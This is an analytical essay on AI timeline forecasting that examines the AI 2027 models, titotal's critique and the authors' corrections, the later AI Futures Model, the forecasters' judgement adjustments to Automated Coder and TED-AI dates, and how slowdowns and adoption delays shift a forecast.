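Everyone who used the models ended up with a personal median later than their model medians. Lifland moved the furthest because he gave some weight to other methods and to the chance that the model was wrong. He didn't publish the weights, but a little doubt is enough to move the median from his models' dates to 2030. Benchmarks and gaps, the model he trusted more, had a 10th percentile of December 2025 and a median of December 2028. A log-normal fitted to those two dates reaches about 60% by mid-2030. If Lifland gave it 83% of the weight, and the other 17% to a view in which no SC arrives by then, the mixture would reach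 50% in mid-2030.

The modelling also brought Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts closer together. In mid-2024, Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was 2035 and Kokotajlo's was 2027. Early versions of the model gave earlier dates than Lifland expected, and by April 2025 his median was 2031. Kokotajlo's median moved later, to 2028. The AI Futures Project quotes him as giving benchmarks and gaps as the main reason, though he suspected that he found it convincing because events such as disappointing results from larger training runs had already changed his intuitions.

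### Why the story stayed in 2027

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when lead author Kokotajlo's median was 2027, so the team originally set the story in his median year. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, about two months before publication.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team kept the story's dates partly because shifting everything to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The timelines forecast was also finished late, and mainly explained the team's reasoning. A companion forecast of how fast AI would improve after the SC had some influence on the spacing between milestones, but the team didn't run the models and then write a story to fit the results. They also thought 2027 was about as defensible as 2028 because it was still the most likely year, though that wasn't how they had originally chosen it.

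### The most likely year and the most likely next step

"The most likely scenario" could also mean a story in which the writer repeatedly asks what is most likely to happen next. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then discarded the result and did it again. A story written this way can reach transformative AI much earlier than the forecaster's modal date.

Suppose a story has four consecutive steps. Each step needs two events to happen in turn, and each event has a constant chance of happening at any moment and takes 3 months on average. A step's most likely length is then 3 months, and its average length is 6. A writer who gives every step its most likely length reaches the end in 12 months. But the most likely total is 21 months, the median is 23, and there is only a 5% chance of finishing within 12. As with adding medians, this happens because a step can exceed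 its most likely length by far more than it can fall short of it.

Here too, the problem disappears if a single unknown makes all the steps fast or all of them slow. Lifland expects the stages of AI progress to be strongly correlated in this way. If automating coding takes little computing power and few new ideas, later milestones probably need less of both too. So the bias in a story like *AI 2027* is probably real but smaller than in the example.

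The bias also can't explain the date of the SC, because the authors had fixed that in advance. Their mode was 2027, the single year in which they thought an SC was most likely to arrive. They also made some corrections to keep the story from being too uneventful. For example, no particular algorithmic breakthrough is likely in a given month, but they expected some before the SC, so they included a couple.

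Which event is most likely also depends on how finely the writer divides the possibilities. AI 2027's authors thought misaligned AI was more likely than aligned AI, but there are many ways to be misaligned, and each specific goal they considered was less likely than good alignment. They chose misalignment first and then the goal. In the interview, Lifland recalls giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

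By mid-2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* has an SC arriving 23 months after publication. At 70–90% of that speed, it would take 26 to 33 months and arrive between about May and December 2027. A scenario set before its authors' medians should usually run ahead of events, so the slower pace doesn't suggest that they misjudged it.

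### titotal's critique

The most thorough criticism of the models came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the code as well as the text, and objected above all to the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then even infinitely many doublings take only

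4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in January 2029 whatever its starting length, even without any speed-up from AI research. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The original model also treated the 10% as certain, although few inputs affect the forecast more.

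METR's 11 data points are too few to show which curve is right, and titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting them, without endorsing any.

| Assumption about the trend | Reaches Jurkovic's required horizon | Reaches Lifland's |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The accelerating curve in the forecast | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
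| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

The simulation in the benchmarks-and-gaps model used the forecasters' own date ranges, not the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The fit also depended on assuming that scores would level off around 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve levelled off close to the current score. That result isn't believable either, since the top tenth of human attempts had scored about 1.22 or more, but it shows how little the data constrained the ceiling.

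titotal also found that a well-known graph of the *AI 2027* trend didn't come from the model. The caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling where the model used 10%, and two of the scenario's authors had compared new AI models with this graph and presented the match as evidence for their forecast.

### What the authors conceded

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The most important error was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. The speed-up was supposed to grow slowly at first, reaching 1.87x halfway to the SC, but the code gave 3.06x. When run backwards, the code also implied that AI assistance had once made research slower than it would have been without AI. With the intended formula, the two median-parameter runs above take about 25 and 49 months, up from 20 and 39. The AI Futures Project estimates that the correction moves the median of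 the simulations by nine months.

The authors also apologized for the graph and later found another bug in it. They withdrew an argument that companies' shorter release delays showed progress was accelerating, after titotal pointed out that it implied the opposite. They agreed that the RE-Bench stage had little point and was there partly because they had run out of time.

The corrections, together with Johnson's suggestions and a few of the authors' own, moved Lifland's median in the trend model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors think their main conclusion survived, because 30% is still a serious possibility. That is a fair defence of writing the scenario, but the median moved more than two years within months of publication, so it was never precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2029.

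None of this moved the mode much. In Lifland's first round of corrections, in May 2025, the medians of the two models moved 18 and 15 months later. The mode of the trend model moved from 2026 to 2027, and the mode of the benchmarks-and-gaps model went from 2027 to a tie between 2027 and 2028. titotal compared Lifland's simulations with and without AI speeding up research, and noticed that removing the speedup made the median four years later but left the peak in the same place. So the claim that 2027 was about the most likely year could hold even if the median was wrong by years.

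The authors continued to defend the accelerating curve, and by December 2025 they thought they should have given it a probability above 45%. They argue that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. They also think that planning and correcting mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal doubts this, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

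The infinite-horizon argument is reasonable, but it only shows that the trend must bend upwards eventually. It doesn't establish whether that happens at a horizon of one day or ten years, which decides between 2027 and the 2030s. The authors have a good answer to the 15-nanosecond test. They tie the doubling time to the AI's ability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

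The technical dispute reflects a disagreement about what a model has to achieve before people use it. titotal wants strong theory or a good match with past data, declines to offer an alternative forecast, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. For example, someone who decides to go to law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless too soon, whether or not they put a number on it. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thanks titotal for the substance of the critique but thinks the demand for a close match with past data sometimes goes too far.

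The six curves are still a strong argument for a wider distribution than the model produced. Lifland's personal forecast was wider and later than his trend model's. After the corrections, the model's median was within months of his personal median, so his allowance for unknown errors was about the right size.

### The dispute over the title

*Comments on AI 2027* criticizes the scenario's title for stating something its authors didn't believe. The forecasters' medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033, so by their own estimates the warning would probably look false just before people needed it.

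Lifland answered that Jurkovic and the FutureSearch team, who gave two of those three medians, hadn't written the scenario. Everyone who had written it had a modal year of roughly 2027 and gave an SC at least about a 20% chance of arriving by then. Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%. Lifland thought it was unclear whether a scenario should use the median or the mode, provided the chance of arrival by the modal year was substantial. He shared the worry about losing credibility if 2027 passed without an SC, and said that perhaps they should have set the scenario later.

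The answer works well for Kokotajlo, whose median was early 2028, only months after the year in the title. It works less well for a co-author who gave an SC only a 20% chance by the end of 2027. The supplement contained a fuller explanation, but far more people saw the title. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Within two months, several newspapers had still confused the most likely year with the medians.

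## The AI Futures Model: adjusting a simulation by judgement

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the two *AI 2027* timelines models with a single new one, the AI Futures Model. The project publishes the model output next to its forecasters' own all-things-considered forecasts and explains the differences, so we can see how each forecaster got from one to the other.

### What the model produces

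The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The forecaster guesses how long a time horizon an AC would need, and the model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that takes. It then calculates when the leading company will have that much. AI speeds up research as it automates more coding, which brings the date forward.

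In the second stage, AIs catch up with the best human researchers in research taste, which produces the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, they improve themselves without human help, passing Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) on the way to superintelligence. Some simulations get from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others the feedback loop dies out and progress has to wait for more computing power.

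With Lifland's inputs, the AC median was late 2030. With every input set to Lifland's median, the new model dated the superhuman coder (SC) to December 2031, while the old trend model, on its accelerating curve, dated it to January 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this roughly five-year difference to a smaller effect of AI on research before the SC arrives, and about one year each to new input estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments use up.

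Some of the first two years came from fixing the formula error that titotal had found, and some came from modelling diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. In the new model, software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to research effort divided by S^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A one-off doubling of effort therefore speeds up progress only temporarily.

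So most of the five years came from rethinking the model, and little from news about AI. The new model gives only a 9% chance that the SC arrives before the old trend model's median. Anyone who had relied on the old simulations without adjusting them would have been badly overconfident, which is a good reason to adjust the new ones.

### Two ways to distrust the same model

Lifland moved his AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the old model in April 2025, and by December he thought his later date looked closer to the truth than that model's. He adjusted the new model less because it had been tested more, making the median wait about 1.3 times as long, compared with about 1.4 times before. He also worried that training data, which the model assumes improves in step with algorithms, could slow progress if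 AI-generated examples turn out to be a poor substitute for real ones.

Lifland moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Measured from the start of 2026, his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away. A log-normal with the same 10th percentile and median would have its 90th percentile 6.5²/1.5 ≈ 28 years away, in 2054. His 90th percentile is more than twice as far away.

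The size of these changes suggests that Lifland thinks most of the problems the model leaves out would delay the AC by years or decades without ruling it out. A shortage of data is one such problem. If he had instead mixed the model with a view in which the AC never arrives, the forecast would have a different shape. A log-normal fitted to the model's median and 90th percentile reaches about 57% by mid-2032, and lowering that to 50% takes a weight of roughly 13% on "never". The total could then never exceed 87%, so the forecast would have no 90th percentile, whereas Lifland's has one.

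Kokotajlo used different inputs, which put the AC in late 2029. One big difference was the required time horizon, which he estimated at 3 years and Lifland at roughly 125. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, objected in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that 3 years, let alone 125, was far more than an AI would need to automate most coding. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years. The two estimates are 5.4 doublings apart, which would take two and a half years at a steady 5.5 months per doubling, or less if the doublings speed up.

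Kokotajlo kept the model's median. He felt intuitively that the AC couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, and he had learned to trust such intuitions a little. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. But he was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend and felt he should err towards later dates. He made both tails fatter, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence even by 2050.

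Both forecasters distrusted the model, but they disagreed about whether its dates were likely to be too early or too late. Lifland made his AC median about 1.5 years later than the model's. A general argument for adjusting in that direction is that modellers can overlook obstacles, which add time. They can also overlook shortcuts, and Lifland thought they had done so in the later stages, where the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He therefore made his TED-AI median about 1.5 years earlier than the model's. Together, the two adjustments reduced the gap between the medians from about five and a half years to two and a half.

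### Sixteen months of medians

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | | | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | | | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
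| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | November 2028 | |

(A reader's comment is the source for Kokotajlo's TED-AI median in August.)

The forecasts moved even more over longer periods. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for general AI moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, partly because he suspected that people working on AI safety were biased towards early dates.

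During 2025 both forecasters moved their forecasts later. Lifland's reasons were the corrections to the old model, early results from the new one, and "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In 2026 both moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this to faster progress in coding than they had expected. Their estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

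Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need from 3 years to 1, because he was impressed by Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6. At 4 months per doubling, that brings the forecast forward by about six months, before counting any acceleration. The change was as much a personal judgement as Lifland's extra year and a half, but Kokotajlo made it to an input, so comparing the model's output with his final forecast would not reveal it.

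Lifland's and Kokotajlo's AC medians were about two and a half years apart in December and just over two years apart in August. But their disagreement grew in relative terms, because Lifland's median wait until AC went from about 1.7 times Kokotajlo's to 2.7 times. When a reader pointed out the same pattern for TED-AI in the comments on the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Lifland replied that the ratio was a poor measure, because medians one day and ten days away would call for much the same action. He still found it "somewhat concerning" that the absolute difference hadn't shrunk.

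### Three anchors for one milestone

The time horizon an AC needs was always the model's weak point. In December Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether a time horizon of one month would be enough or an AC would need one of 100 years. Those are ten doublings apart, or about three and a half years at four months per doubling.

The shape of the trend matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and Kwa found that changing it could move the AC's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. In December, Kokotajlo had replaced his accelerating trend with a steady one and changed nothing else, which delayed the AC by five years.

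In August 2026 the project added two other ways to set the capability level at which the AC arrives. In the first, the forecaster estimates today's coding uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model uses these estimates to calculate when AIs could do all the coding by themselves.

The second is the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reached the AC, and the model extends the relationship to that point. The authors expected growth to slow, so their median estimates of the current rate were 5x to 7x a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown 10x a year for several years. They gave revenue less weight than uplift. Several readers would have given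 it even less, since pilot projects and deals financed by suppliers can raise revenue without any change in capability.

Each author chose weights for the three anchors, and the model combined the results in a mixture. Every author gave the most weight to uplift. Kokotajlo gave it about half, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog who copied the figures from the forecast page.

### Working the uplift model

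The simple, three-input version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus 1. The reason for subtracting 1 is clearest in Kwa's model. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, people only have to do the remaining 1 − f, and

uplift = 1/(1 − f), so uplift − 1 = f/(1 − f).

The right-hand side is the odds that AI can do a given piece of work. Kwa assumes that these odds rise as a power of effective compute. Uplift minus 1 therefore grows exponentially as long as effective compute does.

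Kokotajlo's medians (2x today, 20x at the AC and a doubling time of 5 months) put the AC 21 months away, in May 2028. The table shows the results for other doubling times and requirements, all starting from 2x in mid-August 2026.

| Doubling time | AC at 10x | AC at 20x | AC at 32x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
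| 7 months | June 2028 | February 2029 | July 2029 |

The full model's median requirement is 32x. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x because the model doesn't account for AIs being able to complete some coding tasks despite being less efficient at them than people. With a 5-month doubling time, using 20x instead of 32x shifts the date by less than four months. This is a big improvement on time horizons, where the range of plausible requirements shifted the date by years.

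The doubling time now matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. The two-month figure comes from only two surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026. The second survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. The surveys also aren't quite comparable because, according to the AI Futures Project, the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean.

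Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate the excess over 1x by the same factor every time, the estimated doubling time is still correct. Kokotajlo set the doubling time, the most important number in the simple model, to 5 months instead of 3.5, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, felt that growth was slower.

Kwa's note gives another check. It puts annual growth at 5x for software efficiency and 2.6x for computing power, or 13x combined. Given Kwa's range for how quickly extra compute turns into automation, uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months, with a middle value of about 9. At 9 months, uplift would grow from 1.6x in January 2026 to 20x around the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end of the range. However, the note dates from February, before the 4x survey.

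The estimate of today's uplift could also be too low. In July, Kwa (2026) looked at Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. AI helps most with the coding part of the job, so coding uplift should be higher than that. If it was 3x and Kokotajlo's other inputs stayed the same, the wait would be 16 months instead of 21. But the assumption about lines of code is doubtful. Greenblatt thought that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in October 2025 but that most of this code was of low value, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

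One reader raised the more basic objection that however much AI multiplies the output of human programmers, the product is zero if there are no programmers. This is true in Kwa's model. An uplift of 20x means AI does 95% of the work, and if nobody can do the other 5%, a company that fires its engineers produces nothing. It would always rather give up AI than its engineers, so the AC would never arrive. The AI Futures Model avoids this by letting the curve for automated tasks rise past 100%, so that eventually AIs can do every task. That seems reasonable in the long run, since it would be strange if some coding tasks stayed out of reach forever. But uplift only measures progress on the tasks AI can already do, and the last few could take longer than the trend suggests.

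### When three methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave almost the same AC date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so the agreement made him slightly more confident. He found that a fourth method also agreed. The AC arrives in mid-2027 if events keep moving at 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 if they move at 60%.

A mixture doesn't become narrower when its components agree, since mixing three identical curves gives the same curve. Kokotajlo therefore had to narrow his forecast by hand, and whether he should have depends on how independent the methods' errors are. If each method's date has a typical error of 12 months, averaging three dates reduces it to 7 months when the errors are independent, but only to 11 months when their correlation is 0.8.

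The correlation is probably high. All three anchors feed into the same model, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power and staff, so a mistake in those assumptions affects every date. The evidence overlaps too, because coding agents that got much better in early 2026 would have raised time horizons, uplift and revenue together. The comparison with *AI 2027* is partly based on those same measures.

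One person also chose all the inputs, which leaves a lot of room for that person's expectations to influence the result. As an invented example, suppose the leading company's revenue must grow 20-fold before the AC arrives. That takes 22 months if revenue grows 5x a year and 16 months at 10x. If it must grow 100-fold, at 6x a year, it takes 31 months. A forecaster who already expects the AC in about a year and a half could easily judge the inputs that give that date to be more plausible than the others, even without doing the arithmetic.

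Lifland and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift estimates.

The authors' disagreement with one another also suggests that the agreement between Kokotajlo's three anchors is weaker evidence than it looks. If the data determined the date, people using the same three methods should get similar answers. The authors' final AC medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Some of that spread comes from their adjustments to the output, but it is still much wider than the gaps between the anchors. In a better test, each author would set the inputs for a single anchor without seeing the others' results.

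### Halstead's cut from 70% to 60%

The third author, Brendan Halstead, published a forecast for the first time in August. The model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

Halstead moved ten percentage points from the years before 2030 to the years after 2035, doubling the later period's share from about 10% to 20%. The probability for the years in between stayed at about 20%. Lifland's adjustment in December delayed the AC by a moderate amount in many futures, while Halstead's is closer to assuming a roughly one-in-eight chance that the model is badly wrong.

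Halstead's reasons are more mixed than the result. Two favour an earlier AC, because AIs seemed closer to human-level research taste than the authors had thought and investment in computing power looked stronger than the model assumed. Two favour a later AC, because AIs' honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than their technical skill and become the bottleneck, and because there might be unknown problems.

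Lifland and colleagues published a chart in August that gives three percentiles for each author's AC forecast. The last column is the 90th percentile of a log-normal with the same 10th percentile and median as the author's forecast.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Log-normal 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 2040 |
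| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 2040 |

The 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo's curve is now about as skewed as a log-normal, which is surprising because he deliberately fattened both tails eight months earlier. He gives the AC only a 10% chance of arriving after April 2030. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so that 10% doesn't include the chance of a government stopping it.

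### A researcher that arrives after the expert

The reader who quoted Kokotajlo's weights also noticed that his all-things-considered median for TED-AI, November 2028, was a month earlier than his median for SAR, December 2028. This order is odd because an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should already be able to do AI research.

If one milestone always comes before another, its probability must be at least as high on every date:

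P(SAR by date) ≥ P(TED-AI by date).

Every percentile of SAR, including the median, must then come no later than the same percentile of TED-AI. The definitions alone don't quite guarantee that SAR comes first, since TED-AI only has to automate 95% of remote jobs and AI research could be among the other 5%. But according to Kwa's summary, the model defines TED-AI as a certain distance above SAR, so SAR comes first in every simulation.

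The simulations alone therefore can't have produced the reversed medians. Kokotajlo most likely adjusted one curve and not the other. In August he said his forecast assumed faster progress after the AC than the model did, and he published final forecasts for the AC, TED-AI and superintelligence, but didn't discuss one for SAR. The reader also quoted a SAR median of November 2028 from the uplift part of the model, before any adjustment. That is only a month before December 2028, so he had probably left the SAR curve at or near the model's output and moved the TED-AI curve earlier.

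An error of one month would be negligible in a forecast this uncertain, but the real error is larger, because going from SAR to TED-AI should take some time. If TED-AI's median is right, SAR's should be some way before November 2028. People who use the SAR date to plan for the start of runaway AI research would plan for a later date than Kokotajlo presumably expects.

Halstead's method avoids the problem by reweighting whole simulations, each of which contains a date for every milestone, in the right order. To cut the chance of an AC before 2030 from 70% to 60%, Halstead could count each simulation with an AC before 2030 as 0.86 of a simulation and each one with an AC after 2035 as two. The TED-AI forecast then comes from the same reweighted simulations, after limiting how long the step from AC to TED-AI can take, so the combined curves can't cross.

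A forecaster can also adjust the length of a stage and add it to the date of the previous milestone. In December Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the AC from 43% to 60%. This method also keeps the milestones in order, but the forecaster must decide whether an early AC tends to be followed by a short stage, as it is in the model. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced, because far more computing power will be available if the AC comes late, and the next stage might then be very fast.

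The same reader reported that, since April, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI had moved from 2027 to 2028 and his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. His median, however, had moved earlier by more than half a year. These changes are consistent because the mode of a skewed forecast moves closer to its median when the forecast gets narrower. Here that was enough to move the mode later even though the median moved earlier.

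### Does judgement bring the bias back?

A forecaster who changes a model's forecast because it feels wrong may just be restoring their original opinion. Kokotajlo's adjustment based on private information is an extreme case, because nobody else can check that information.

The authors' grading of *AI 2027* gives a small example of how this can go wrong. Their worst miss was public interest in AI, which had hardly risen according to the survey they had chosen in advance. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. A commenter replied that they mostly meet people who are interested in AI, and that they should trust the survey more than their impressions. One author agreed that people who knew nothing else should trust the survey.

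Judgement can also change from one day to the next. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at their numbers more closely, they said they were instead close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI, and that their views evidently weren't very stable.

But leaving the output alone wouldn't remove the judgement, because someone had to choose the 33 inputs, most without much data, and the weights on the three anchors. Kokotajlo's cut in the required time horizon moved the date more than many explicit adjustments would. Kwa's simpler model has eight parameters and reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032, which suggests that much of the original's complexity isn't essential. Kwa still describes the inputs as basically educated guesses, though a smaller model makes it easier to see where the guesses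 are.

An explicit final adjustment is the easiest kind of judgement to inspect. Lifland's readers know that he added a year and a half, and why, and they can subtract it if they disagree. It is more worrying when a forecaster keeps changing the inputs until the output looks right, then cites that output as support for their view.

There is very little evidence on whether these adjustments improve accuracy. Lifland cites the April 2025 adjustment, which looked good by December. The one he made that December looks bad so far, since by November 2026 he and his colleagues expected even SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Both assessments rely on later forecasts by the same people, because no AC has arrived yet. Scoring the raw output and the adjusted forecast separately would be more informative. This needn't wait for the AC if both include predictions of next year's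 uplift, revenue and time horizons.

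## Adding delays: supply limits, regulation, adoption and deliberate slowdown

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's three forecasters noticed that they had never agreed whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but the AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters hadn't thought much about it and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to forecast from then on what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

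A forecaster who adds the delays back has to decide how each one works. A chip shortage slows progress towards a capability, slow adoption matters only once the capability exists, and a long pause may never happen. These delays affect the median and the mode in different ways.

### A slower growth rate

Suppose a milestone is T years away at the current rate of progress, and that s years from now progress slows to a fraction r of that rate. If T is greater than s, the wait becomes

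s + (T − s)/r.

A slowdown doesn't change the wait for a milestone that arrives before it starts. If the speed of progress halves two years from now, a wait of 18 months stays the same, but 3 years becomes 4, 5 becomes 8 and 10 becomes 18.

The formula keeps the waits in the same order, so a forecaster can apply it to each percentile separately. In the log-normal forecast with σ = 1, the median moves from 5 years to 8 and the 90th percentile from 18 to 34. The mode stays at 1.8 years because the slowdown hasn't started by then.

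Shortages of chips or electricity usually slow only part of progress. In Kwa's estimates quoted earlier, software efficiency grows 5x a year and computing power 2.6x, or 13x combined. If shortages cut the growth of computing power to 1.5x, the combined figure falls to 7.5x. On a logarithmic scale that is 79% of the old rate, so a 5-year wait becomes 6.4 years. With no growth in computing power, it becomes 8 years. The 8-year figure is probably too low, because researchers need computing power for experiments, and software would also improve more slowly if computing power stopped growing.

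A deliberate slowdown can work the same way. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to predict the effects of policies that leave less computing power for AI development. In November it published a proposal for such a policy, which it calls "pacing" AI by reallocating compute.

### An extra stage after the capability

Adoption and physical construction add time after the AI exists. If the delay doesn't depend on when the capability arrives, the chance of seeing its effects in year y is

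P(effects in y) = sum over all delays d of P(capability in y − d) × P(delay is d).

Suppose the invented table from the first section is the forecast for a capability, and the capability's effects on the economy follow one year later with a probability of 40%, two years later with 25%, three years with 15%, five years with 10% and ten years with 10%. This delay is skewed, with a mode of 1 year, a median of 2 and a mean of 2.85.

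The effects arrive in 2030 if the capability arrives in 2029, 2028 or 2027 and the delay is one, two or three years respectively, so the chance is 0.40 × 12% + 0.25 × 15% + 0.15 × 8% = 9.75%. No other year has a higher chance. 2030 is two years after the capability's most likely year, although the most likely delay is one year. The median moves 2.8 years, from July 2031 to May 2034. This is more than the median delay because the medians of skewed stages don't generally sum to the median of the total.

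The calculation changes if the length of the delay is related to the date of capability. Late capability might come with a long delay, since expensive computing power would slow both research and rollout. Early capability could also come with a long delay, because factories, regulations and trained staff would not be ready for an AI that arrived in 2027. The table shows both extremes alongside the independent case, using the same capability dates and delays in all three.

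| | Median | Mode | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | July 2031 | 2028 | 45% | 95% |
| Effects, delay independent of date | May 2034 | 2030 | 21% | 86% |
| Effects, longest delays after the latest dates | July 2033 | 2029 | 35% | 80% |
| Effects, longest delays after the earliest dates | January 2034 | 2033 | 0% | 93% |

Changing the correlation moves the median date for the effects by less than a year, so a forecaster who reports only a median can almost ignore it. But the mode varies by four years, and the chance of seeing the effects by the end of 2030 ranges from zero to 35%.

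### Should a forecast include the chance of a slowdown?

The AI Futures Project says it leaves slowdowns out because a forecast conditional on no slowdown is more informative than an attempt to estimate how likely various levels of slowdown are. That seems right for a group whose model covers AI research but not politics. Readers who know more about politics can add their own estimates. A government deciding whether to slow AI down also needs to know what happens if it does nothing, and an unconditional date would already include someone's guess about its decision.

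Lifland and colleagues also have a stake in whether a slowdown happens. In their November update, they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. If their forecast included the chance of a slowdown, they would partly be predicting whether their own advocacy will succeed.

On the other hand, most people want to know what will actually happen. Someone choosing a degree doesn't care whether a technical problem or a treaty delayed the AI that took their job. A conditional forecast is also hard to score. If governments intervene in 2027 and the Automated Coder (AC) arrives in 2031, nobody can say whether a forecast of 2028 that assumed no intervention was wrong.

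The condition is also vague. The AI Futures Project gives only one example of what it excludes, which is government intervention. It is unclear whether progress is still as fast as technically feasible if a town refuses to allow a data centre, or if a company spends four months on safety tests. In November the wording changed to "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is looser because it permits small slowdowns. The condition is also easily omitted, as it is in the title of that same post, which puts the intelligence explosion in 2027.

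On balance, the conditional forecast is the better one for this group to publish, but someone also has to estimate how likely its condition is to hold. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked for a group to do this by publishing regular timeline updates on governance. Another reader, who forecasts professionally for Metaculus, replied that they had been "loosely tracking" the chance of a pause and had used it in their forecasts of labour automation.

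### Converting one forecast into the other

Until such a group exists, readers can do the conversion themselves. Let F(t) be the conditional probability of arrival by time t. Suppose there is a probability p that a pause starts at time s and stops all progress for L years. The unconditional probability is

- F(t) before the pause would start,
- (1 − p) × F(t) + p × F(s) while it would be in force,
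- (1 − p) × F(t) + p × F(t − L) after it would end.

Halstead's August forecast gives the AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 and 90% by January 2050. Drawing straight lines between these points gives a 30% chance by January 2028.

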